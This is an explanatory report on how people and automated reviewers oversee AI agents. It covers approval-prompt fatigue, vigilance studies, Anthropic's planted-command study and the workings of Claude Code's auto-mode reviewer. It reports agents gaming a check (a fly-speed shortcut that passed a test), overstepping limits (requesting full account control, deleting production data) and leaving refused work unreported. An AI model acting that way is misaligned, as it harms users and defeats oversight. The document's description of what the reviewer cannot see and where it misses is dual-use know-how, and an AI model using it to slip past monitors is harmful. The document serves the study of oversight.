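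Operators often have much more to catch up on with AI agents. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of about 3,200 words of output for a single user task. Reading that takes more than 13 minutes at the average adult speed of 238 words a minute. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh's report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a team of five agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, or about half an hour's reading.

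A developer who switches between agents may have to get back into the same project repeatedly. Suppose it takes four minutes to get back into a project and one minute to answer a question about it. Six questions, two from each of three projects, take 18 minutes if the developer handles one project at a time. They take 30 minutes if the developer changes projects after every question. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues focused on one window and then couldn't remember, or even find, the instructions given in another.

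A short question can spare the operator most of this reading, but only if it includes the facts needed to answer it. "May I delete this folder?" takes a second to read, but a safe answer may depend on what the folder contains and whether anyone has a copy.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

According to Markey's office, all seven companies gave assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The school-bus incident in Austin casts doubt on those assurances.

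In that incident, an empty Waymo taxi stopped for a bus that was picking up children, then drove past it after an operator wrongly answered "No" to the taxi's prompt about the bus's signals. According to the NTSB, the morning was clear and dry, and the stop arms were still out when the taxi passed. Four other vehicles passed the bus after the taxi stopped and before the operator answered, and a fifth followed the taxi past it.

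The taxi was right to stop, and it moved only after getting the wrong answer. The companies' examples of vehicles rejecting advice involve things a vehicle can detect for itself, such as a cyclist or an object in its path. Here the road ahead may well have been clear, and the danger was that a child might cross. The taxi had asked about the signals that required it to wait, so unless its own sensors gave it strong evidence that they were on, it had little reason to reject the answer.

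Requiring a second operator to confirm a "no" might have helped, because a wrong "no" could put a child in danger, while a wrong "yes" delays an empty taxi. If each operator were wrong once in 100 such questions, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. In practice, the improvement would probably be smaller, because both would see the same images and could misread them in the same way.

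Markey's office asks whether the operator had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The operator was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff doesn't explain this mistake. A slow connection seems an unlikely cause, since the signals were apparently on the whole time and several vehicles had time to pass. The operator might have had a poor view, misread the image or pressed the wrong button. The NTSB's preliminary account, published in March 2026, gives no probable cause.

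The case shows that a wrong answer can lead a car to break a traffic law meant to protect children. It doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the cars reliably reject advice that would cause a collision. Remote staff who answered 100,000 questions a week and got 99.99% right would still give ten wrong answers a week. Austin's school district reported several other incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, but in its account, the NTSB does not say whether remote staff played any part in them. In November 2026, federal regulators opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

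The companies' letters do little to fill this gap. Senator Markey asked the companies to report every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had none. Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential, Zoox referred to its public crash reports, and Tesla did not answer the question.

Companies have procedures for mistakes they find. Waymo immediately withdraws the operator's certification and requires retraining. May Mobility recreates poorly handled cases as simulations for training, and Tesla audits a random selection of requests. These audits can miss a mistake if the reviewer looks at the same unclear image as the operator. In Austin, the bus had its own cameras, which provided a record independent of Waymo.

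### Rejecting plans and approving prompts

Coding agents also ask users to approve plans for whole tasks, and they use permission prompts to ask about single actions such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts.

One explanation for the 97% approval rate is that most prompts are harmless. A coding agent may ask to run tests or list files many times in a session, and a careful user would approve nearly all of these requests. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably routine, but suspects that many users also approve them without reading.

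Plans and prompts also require different kinds of judgment. A plan usually arrives before the work starts, in ordinary language, when the user still has the goal in mind. Rejecting it is an easy way to ask for changes, and the user may do so only because they prefer another design. A prompt can arrive in the middle of other work and show a command that is hard to interpret. Many of the rejected plans may have been safe, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how much more carefully people check for danger.

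The 3% figure on its own is also weak evidence of whether people catch dangerous commands. If 100 out of 100,000 prompts are dangerous and users reject 3,000 in total, those rejections could include all 100 dangerous commands or none of them.

Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. At that rate, people would stop about 14 of the 100 dangerous commands in the example. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. They also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Anthropic published the results while promoting an automated replacement for these prompts, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Even so, the result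 is strong evidence that harmless prompts are only part of the explanation.

Reviewing plans can't fully replace reviewing actions. A user may sensibly approve a plan to remove old test files, and the agent may then choose the wrong folder. Reviewing the plan lets the user correct the goal, but the mistake appears only in the command.

### ParallelPilot: easier to follow, no easier to correct

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to help developers keep track of several coding agents. Its planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file. A logger keeps a full record of each session, a medium-length summary and a very short one. A dashboard shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer.

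The researchers tested ParallelPilot with 16 people from their company's research and engineering staff. All had run coding agents in parallel before, but 15 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each person worked on two small apps, one with ParallelPilot and one without, and had 20 minutes to complete six tasks on each. The researchers varied which app and which setup came first.

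| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| People who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help, out of 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Disruption from switching sessions, out of 7 | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Feeling in control, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 |

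Participants completed 63% more tasks per minute with ParallelPilot. They also found it much easier to notice when an agent needed them. But the last two rows, on control and redirecting agents, show no statistically significant improvement. With 16 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit, though any gain was clearly much smaller than the gain in noticing requests. Nine participants found no difference between the two setups in how easy it was to verify the agents' work.

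The summaries may even have made some participants less familiar with the work. Without ParallelPilot, they had to reconstruct what each agent was doing whenever they switched sessions, which was tiring but helped them remember. One participant described using the tool as "giving up my internal representation". Another noticed that they tended to keep moving forward and ask fewer follow-up questions.

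Participants were not asked to review the code. The researchers checked that each completed task matched a change in the code but did not measure how well participants verified the work, so some of the extra speed could have come from less careful inspection. The sessions were also too short to show what happens when a developer returns to a project after a day away. Long and colleagues recommend giving developers a quick way to get from a summary to the code and evidence behind it.

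### When the result looks right

An operator can also approve work that looks correct but isn't. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex did ordinary scientific tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average those results across the group. The agent instead used a single fly, which happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

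Suppose three flies have speeds of 8, 10 and 12, and a shortcut takes the middle speed as the average. It gives 10, which is correct. If the speeds in the next experiment are 8, 10 and 18, the average is 12, but the shortcut still gives 10. An operator who had approved the first result would have had no warning that the method could fail.

Another possible error was even harder to see. The agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moved data between them without adjusting for this could shift every label by one video frame. The program would run without an error message, and the graph would still look plausible.

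Ryo, the lead researcher, looked for a few signs that the analysis still matched the behaviour of a real fly. A walking fly's left and right legs move alternately, so on a graph, the line for one leg should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes far less time than reading the whole log, but Ryo had to know how flies walk to think of it. The check also wouldn't catch the one-frame error, because the lines would still alternate.

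Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand what the agent can do, can see enough of its work and have enough control to change what it does. A pause button lets them stop the agent, but they also need to know when to use it. The observations come from one laboratory and a small number of cases, so they show how these failures happen but not how common they are. The team was also testing agents and usually examined the agents' work afterwards, whereas an operator may have to respond while the agent is still running.

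Better initial instructions could prevent some of these errors. The laboratory compared short prompts, which gave the goal, the data and the desired output, with long ones that also explained intermediate steps and file formats. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt, but it used more tokens and so cost more to run. Someone also has to write the long prompt and know in advance which details the agent is likely to get wrong.

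## How workload and fatigue change error rates

Operators' error rates can change during a shift, and people often put this down to fatigue. At least four different effects go by that name:

- overload, when requests arrive faster than an operator can handle them well
- loss of vigilance, when someone who has been watching for a long time notices less
- habit, when someone who has approved many similar requests approves the next one without reading it
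- rarity, when someone looks but misses a danger because it almost never appears

Overload, boredom, reduced vigilance and the rarity of dangerous requests need different remedies. An overloaded operator needs fewer requests, but a bored one may do better with more. A break may restore vigilance, but it won't make dangerous requests more common.

### Overload and the 70% figure

According to an often-quoted rule, performance drops once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time. Lee, Kolling and Lewis describe three supporting studies in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*. In 1978, Schmidt used air traffic control simulations and a queueing model, and found that average delay rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65% to 75%. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain found that people performed significantly worse above 70% utilisation in a task that involved redirecting cruise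 missiles. A 2010 study of people controlling several drones found a similar effect.

Schmidt's result is about delays, and queueing alone can produce it. In the simple formula for one person and one queue, the average wait rises from 1.9 times the handling time at 65% utilisation to 3 times at 75%, with no sudden jump at 70%. Waits grow this quickly even if the operator never makes a mistake.

Lee and colleagues measured errors directly. They had 28 students with no air traffic experience set the speed of each new aircraft so that it wouldn't pass too close to another. Choosing the wrong speed or choosing too late counted as an error. Breaks of about 8 to 30 seconds alternated with 75 seconds to 4 minutes of continuous work. Utilisation, counted from the start of the latest break, therefore climbed to about 90% each time. The error rate rose with it in a straight line:

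error rate = 0.235 + 0.136 × utilisation

This formula gives error rates of 28% at a utilisation of 33%, 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%. The line has no step at 70%, but a straight-line fit would hide a small one. In the earlier queueing example, going from 14 agents to 18 raised utilisation from 70% to 90% and almost quadrupled the average wait, from 7 minutes to 27. By this formula, the same change would add fewer than three errors per hundred decisions.

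The experiment can't fully separate workload from short-term tiredness, because students reached higher utilisation only by working longer without a break. The error rate was high at every level of utilisation, which suggests that the task was hard for beginners, so how much the error rate changed with utilisation may be more useful than how high it was.

Busy operators also take longer to notice that an agent needs them. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, by Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, reports a simulation in which 74 people supervised several kinds of unmanned vehicle. The busier the operators were, the longer vehicles waited because of lapses in attention, and the paper's model predicted better when it included those waits. A busy operator's agents would therefore wait longer than the queueing formulas suggest.

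Utilisation only measures how much of an operator's time requests take up. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) describes mental workload as the load on a person's mental processes, including emotional ones. Two operators can both be busy 70% of the time but have very different mental workloads if one confirms that cars are clean and the other checks changes to a payment system.

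### Watching while little happens

In Norman Mackworth's classic vigilance experiments, published in 1948, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

*Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) used a task closer to supervising a fleet. Twenty-two soldiers in a drone simulator watched a map, pressing one key when a symbol changed and another when a threat appeared. They worked for two hours at 4 events a minute and two hours at 19, with a 15-minute break in between.

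At the slower rate, the soldiers responded correctly to about 92% of events in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% after that. When events came almost five times as often, the same soldiers averaged about 91%, with no significant decline. After the first half hour, their error rate was about half as high at the faster rate as at the slower one.

The evidence that quiet work reduces accuracy is stronger here than the evidence that busy work protects it. An analysis of both workloads together found no significant effect on accuracy. On a second day of testing, accuracy at the faster rate was also highest in the first 15 minutes. Kelley and colleagues tried two remedies that day, a bright light and an extra task, but neither reliably helped. Two of the three groups had only five people, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

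Operators who answer requests do more than watch a screen. In *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019), 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours, and one of their tasks was much like answering approval prompts. The software marked the tanks it identified as enemies in an image of several tanks and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student had 20 seconds to confirm or change the recommendation. Friendly and enemy tanks looked almost the same. The software was right 60% of the time for about half the students and 86.7% for the others.

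With the less reliable software, the students' accuracy was fairly stable for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and returned to its starting level in the last 15 minutes. The drop was largest between 90 and 105 minutes, with an effect size of 1.99 (0.8 counts as large). Students with the more reliable software had a shorter dip. On an easier task, counting green diamonds on a map, accuracy held up better in the second hour.

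The students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and Wohleber et al. think this prompted a final burst of effort. If so, the earlier decline was partly a loss of motivation, since knowing that the end is near shouldn't restore someone who is simply exhausted.

As the session went on, the students confirmed the software's recommendations about tanks less often, even when the software was usually right. Wohleber et al. had expected tired people to rely on it more. But even the better software was wrong more than one time in eight, so the students got regular practice at disagreeing, much more than someone whose approval prompts are nearly always harmless.

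### Full shifts

In *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (2006), Thompson, Lopez and colleagues studied 28 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff at a base in Nevada who worked on Predator drone missions for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Their alertness, mood, and cognitive and piloting performance declined over a shift, whichever shift they worked. The effects tended to be worse on day and night shifts than on evening shifts. Nearly 55% of the participants potentially met the criteria for shift work sleep disorder. Participants who were more bored responded more slowly.

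This study is more realistic than a laboratory study but harder to interpret, because time on duty, poor sleep and more than three years of sustained operations could all have contributed to the results. It also relied on performance tests, and their scores can't be converted into a number of mistakes per mission.

An earlier simulation study, *Crew Simulations for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Applications*, found no such decline in performance, either over a mission or from one day to the next, although there were possible problems at night. Four two-person crews each conducted three missions of 8 to 10 hours. With only eight people, the study could have missed a moderate decline.

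An operator who only has to answer requests may not need to pay attention all the time. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) ran four-hour sessions in which simulated vehicles needed input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time, but four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time. One of those four regularly switched attention between the task and other things, and scored only 1% below the top performer. This is encouraging for robot-gated fleets, where a request can draw the operator's attention back to the task.

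A quiet shift is riskier if it suddenly becomes busy. In *Investigating Mental Workload Changes in a Long Duration Supervisory Control Task*, Boyer, Cummings and colleagues used brain imaging to monitor people who faced a demanding missile-defence task after a long period of boredom. People who were at their least engaged when the demanding task began did worse. Remote staff could face the same problem if a power cut brought hundreds of requests after a slow afternoon.

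Regular alerts might keep some operators ready. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), each participant did one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The results suggest that alerts can help people who are distracted much of the time but may not suit those who can stay focused.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

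In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

A dangerous approval prompt can get past both a supervisor who is paying attention and one who approves requests out of habit, because it is rare and looks like many harmless prompts that came before it.

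Anthropic reproduced this situation in a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one planted dangerous command. It also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, software that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person.

The automated reviewer caught 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), while the testers caught 143 (13.6%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

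Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other numbers in this table follow from those two counts and the totals.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

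If either the person or the automated reviewer could stop a command, the two together would have caught 943 (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than the automated reviewer alone.

The gain was small partly because the testers caught so few commands, and partly because they tended to miss the same ones as the automated reviewer. They caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 6 of the 116 it allowed, or about 5%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116.

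Tiredness can explain only a small part of the testers' failures. They would have missed about 83 of 100 dangerous commands early in a session and 95 after many prompts, so even a break that fully restored their attention would prevent only about 12 of those 95 misses.

The fall from 17% to 5% may also have causes other than tiredness. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when each tester saw the dangerous command. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start, or may have had tasks that produced more routine prompts.

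Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether some people are much better than others at catching them. Perhaps one tester in seven would catch almost every one, and a team could assign its reviews to people like that. Or perhaps every tester would catch about one in seven, and choosing different reviewers would make no difference.

The study used an artificial setting, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the automated reviewer rejected. Without those figures, the catch rates aren't enough to compare the two, since a program that blocked every command would catch 100% of the harmful ones.

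### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

If people become less careful with every prompt, asking them about more actions could lead them to approve more dangerous ones. Turan simulated this using 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Turan labelled 42 of them safe and counted the other 83 as dangerous because they needed approval or should have been blocked.

A scoring program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is:

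r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their reliability starts to fall. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60% of them at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

Turan tried different thresholds and recorded the share of dangerous actions that got through, either because the scoring program allowed them or because the reviewer missed them.

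| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Share of actions sent for review at the best threshold | Danger let through at that threshold | Danger let through if every action is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, reviewing every action was worse than reviewing about two-thirds of them. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer who sees all 125 actions does about 60 of the reviews at the lowest reliability.

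Each unnecessary review early in the queue also pushes every later action back by one place. In a long queue, where reliability falls from 1 to 0.2, that shift means 0.8 fewer catches on average if every later action is dangerous. If two-thirds of the actions in the queue are dangerous, each unnecessary review lets through about 0.5 more dangerous actions on average.

Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than fitting it to measurements of real people, and acknowledges that the advantage of a middle rate follows directly from that assumption. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, so the model treats 125 reviews in one sitting the same as 125 spread over a week.

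None of the experiments above produced a curve like this. The soldiers' accuracy in Kelley et al. fell early and then levelled off. The students in Wohleber et al. recovered at the end. In Lee et al., the error rate depended on the past few minutes of work, with no sign of a build-up over a longer run. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

That low starting catch rate may matter more than how the rate falls as reviews add up. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that, roughly as in Anthropic's study. Reviewing all 125 of Turan's actions in random order, they would catch about 8 of the 83 dangerous ones. If a perfect filter sent them only those 83, they would catch about 10. Fewer requests would help a little, but the reviewer would miss more than 70 dangerous actions either way. Real reviewers would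 probably do better on Turan's set, because dangerous actions are common in it and reviewers would soon learn to look for them.

Turan credits the idea of a reviewer who gets tired to an earlier method, FALCON, which also decides when a model should pass a case to a person. Unlike DeCCaF, the method tested on bank account applications, FALCON models changes in a person's performance using fatigue curves based on psychological research. Turan's curve is simpler, with a flat section, a straight slope and a minimum. Turan knows of no fatigue curve measured on people reviewing AI agents' actions, so it is unclear whether Turan's curve or FALCON's curves are more realistic.

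### When quick approval makes sense

Approving prompts without reading them may be sensible when nearly all of them are safe. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to read a prompt properly, one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, and a careful reader catches half of the dangerous ones. Reading 10,000 prompts takes about 83 hours, so preventing one harmful action takes about 167 hours on average. Unless the typical harm would take longer than that to repair, the user is better off not reading. If one prompt in 500 were dangerous, preventing a harmful action would take about 8 hours, and reading would often be worthwhile.

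Becoming less careful during a session can also be reasonable. Someone who starts with no idea how common dangerous prompts are should become more confident after each safe prompt that the next will be safe too. Under a standard rule in probability, the chance that the next prompt is dangerous after n safe ones is 1/(n + 2), which is 1 in 12 after 10 prompts and 1 in 52 after 50. A fall in the catch rate like the one Anthropic measured could therefore come from learning, without any fatigue.

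The drone study by Wohleber et al. somewhat supports this view, since people who often saw bad recommendations did not start approving everything. Some users also seem to have decided that the prompts aren't worth their time. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but that fits either explanation, because plans give them more reason to object.

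However, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so spotting one may have taken only a quick look. The 30-second estimate would then overstate how long checking takes. An average can also hide a small chance of a very large loss. A user who has approved thousands of harmless commands may reasonably expect the next one to be harmless, but could still lose a production database to it.

The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, so the study can't show how many users would approve the same commands with more at stake. A company can't rely on a prompt that people approve without reading, but the fix depends on why they do it. Breaks might help tired users, while users who have correctly learned that most prompts are safe need fewer prompts, with the risky ones easier to recognise.

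### What breaks and rotation would reveal

A break can help separate these explanations because it lets people rest without changing how common dangerous prompts are. An experiment could give every tester 50 harmless prompts, then split the testers into groups before planting a dangerous one. The table shows what each explanation predicts about the catch rate.

| After 50 harmless prompts | If attention has run down | If users have learned that prompts are safe | If approval has become automatic |
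|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low |
| Take a 15-minute break | Rises | Stays low | Mostly stays low |
| Hear that dangerous prompts have become more common | Rises little | Rises | Rises little |
| See prompts in a new layout | Rises little | Stays low | Rises |

Real users are probably affected by a mixture of these, and a warning or an unfamiliar layout could also make a tired person more alert. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 5% to 17% would take about 105 testers in each group, which is manageable given that Anthropic recruited ten times as many.

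To study shift length, researchers would have to separate the effect of hours worked from the effect of prompts answered. They could give one group 50 prompts in an hour and another group 50 over a whole day, with a dangerous command planted at a random point. If only the number of prompts matters, both groups should do equally badly by the fiftieth.

There is little evidence on breaks. Lee and colleagues compared short breaks followed by short periods of work with longer breaks followed by longer periods of work. Average error rates were between 33% and 35% in every arrangement, with no significant difference. But the longest break was 30 seconds and each run lasted only about 16 to 20 minutes, so the result doesn't show how a 15-minute break would affect errors after a morning of approvals. Kelley and colleagues gave soldiers a 15-minute break, but changed the workload at the same time.

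Studies of rotation have looked mainly at when people work. The adverse effects tended to be greater when the Predator crews rotated quickly between day, evening and night shifts than when they rotated slowly. The second experiment in *Crew Simulations for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Applications* tested 16 operators and found no significant effect of the rotation schedule.

Mitchell and colleagues propose another kind of rotation, in which people who oversee AI agents switch between different tasks or do some of the same work without AI. They also recommend enforced breaks and sharing long or high-stakes jobs among several people. They drew on research into automation but did not test these ideas on people supervising agents.

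They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work and checking whether the operator catches them. This might itself make operators more likely to catch real errors, since Wolfe's experiment suggests that people search better when there is more to find. But if one prompt in 50 were a planted error and one in 10,000 were dangerous, operators would see 200 fakes for every real danger. They might learn to recognise the fakes, or assume that anything alarming was a test.

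Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break. At the rates Anthropic measured, one miss would be a poor sign of tiredness, because testers missed 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% later. A manager would need results from many planted errors to tell whether an operator was getting worse. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. That would be easier to measure, but operators could speed up because they were tired, had formed a habit or had correctly learned that the requests were safe.

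## Software that answers routine requests

If people approve dangerous actions partly because they are asked to approve so many harmless ones, one remedy is to show them fewer requests. In the 2010s, robotics researchers built software that chose which request an operator should handle next, but the operator still answered it. In 2026, makers of coding agents released software that also answers requests.

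### An adviser between ten robots and one operator

In *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration*, Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues (2017) put an advising program between ten robots and one operator. In a simulated warehouse, the robots carried shelves to packing stations. The operator unloaded goods, packed orders and dealt with fallen products that could trap a robot. The program filtered the robots' requests and recommended one action at a time, which the operator could ignore.

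To choose an action, the program estimated how many orders the warehouse would fill in the time left. When it looked only one action ahead, the calculation came to this:

V = C × R(during) + (T − C) × R(after)

C is how long the action takes, T is the time left, and R is the number of orders filled per minute during or after the action. Suppose a box has fallen on the floor. Clearing it takes a minute, during which the robots have to keep away and fill 1.5 orders a minute, but afterward they fill 2.5 a minute. Marking the spot as off limits takes no time, but the detours keep the rate at 2.2. With 10 minutes left, the robots fill 24 orders if the box is cleared and 22 if the spot is marked. With 2 minutes left, they fill 4 if it is cleared and 4.4 if it is marked, so the advice changes from clearing the box to marking the spot.

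The researchers estimated R from 150 hours of simulation and C from the average times of 30 students. They then tested the program with other people, who also used it to search for objects with ten robots.

| Task | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated warehouse, orders filled out of 26 | 22 | 24 |
| Simulated office, objects found out of 40 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| Simulated factory yard, objects found out of 40 | 30.1 | 34.1 |
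| Real office with real robots, objects found out of 20 | 7 | 14.1 |

The gain was largest with real robots, though only 12 people took part in that test. Planning two actions ahead raised the warehouse result from 23.8 orders to 25, but computer science students followed this advice less often (81% of the time, compared with 92%). Students of other subjects followed more than 98% of the advice they got.

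People's willingness to follow advice helps only if the advice is good. While measuring how long actions took, the researchers used a crude version that recommended tasks in the order they arrived, and they paid students extra for following its advice. Those students filled fewer than 8 orders on average.

### Learning an operator's choices

Rosenfeld and colleagues had to work out what made a warehouse productive, whereas Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, tried to learn from the operator. Their program was trained on how someone managed four robots, few enough to follow, and then used what it had learned to direct that person's attention among 12 robots.

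It gives each robot a score φ for how useful it would be to take control of that robot in its current state s. It assumes that the operator chooses robot i with probability:

P(i) = exp(φ(sᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(sⱼ))

If four robots score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the operator should choose them about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% of the time. The program adjusts φ until these probabilities fit the operator's actual choices. An operator with two robots in trouble can help only one, so a simpler program that treats every ignored robot as not needing help can be wrong about the other. In a simulation, the program picked the robot with the highest true score 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler one.

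Twelve people then tried the system in a video game where robots had to reach a goal past hazards. Every 15 steps, the program switched the person to the robot with the highest score. The fleet performed significantly better than when people chose robots themselves, and people found the work easier. Retraining the robots on the new demonstrations brought no significant improvement. In a pilot version, the program only suggested a robot by highlighting it, but people found this confusing and preferred automatic switching. One of the researchers also drove three real robots in a small demonstration.

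The program learned different habits from different people. It sent one person to robots near the goal and another to robots near health packs, because that was where each person's robots tended to fail. It also copies bad habits, so at best it matches the operator's judgment. Once the program makes the choices, the operator stops producing examples that would show a change of mind.

### What Claude Code's auto mode reviews

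In both robot systems, a person still handled each problem. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, lets most actions run without asking anyone. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, an action the agent proposes goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any command at all.
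2. The agent can read files and edit most files in its working folder without review.
3. Nearly everything else goes to an automated reviewer. This is a separate language model, by default Claude Sonnet 5, whichever model the agent itself uses.
4. If the reviewer allows the action, it runs. If not, the agent gets a notice and looks for another way to do the task.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands, except simple lookups. It does not receive the agent's explanations or command results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent could otherwise talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and that results may contain hostile text. Including both also made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Removing the user's messages as well reduced misses further, but the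 reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

A drawback is that if an agent cancels a job the user never mentioned by number, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as deploying to production, permanently destroying files that existed before the session, sending sensitive data elsewhere and merging code that no person has approved. It allows the agent to install software the project already lists and to push ordinary changes to the project's own repository. It also treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block. That instruction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

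In one case at Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing. The agent chose a role with full control of the account, and the reviewer blocked it.

Each review has up to two stages. A quick yes-or-no check errs on the side of blocking, and the model reasons at length only about the actions this check flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that had exceeded what users wanted, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true figure for the full process could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. These results are for an earlier reviewer, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

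When an agent delegates work, the person's original request may no longer be visible. The new agent receives its instructions from the first agent, so everything it does can look authorised. Claude Code therefore reviews the task before the new agent starts, each action while it works, and the whole record when it finishes.

### When control returns to the person

When the reviewer blocks an action, the user sees a notification and can retry the action with manual approval. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Once the user approves an action, auto mode resumes.

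Mistaken blocks tend to cluster. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems. One missing fact, such as which storage the company owns, can make it block every step of a legitimate task. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, three mistaken blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance, and it would take about 5,000 reviewed actions to reach 20 in total.

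Some sessions run unattended, so the agent has no one to ask. When such a session reaches the limit, Claude Code refuses the action and the agent carries on with the rest of the job. Unless the agent reports the refusal, a person who reads only the final result may not notice that part of the job was never done.

### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. From accounts that had agreed to such analysis, it took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions.

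These rates cover only the sessions that the safety systems flagged. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode. If the systems flagged 1,000 of each, 63 manual sessions and 24 auto-mode sessions would be harmful. If they flagged 3,000 auto-mode sessions instead, the auto-mode figure would rise to 72. Auto mode would do more harm overall if the systems flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, but Anthropic does not report how often they flagged either kind.

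The flagging rates could easily differ. If a blocked attempt is enough to flag a session, for example, auto mode would have many flagged sessions in which nothing bad happened, and its percentage would look low. Neither figure includes harm that the safety systems didn't notice.

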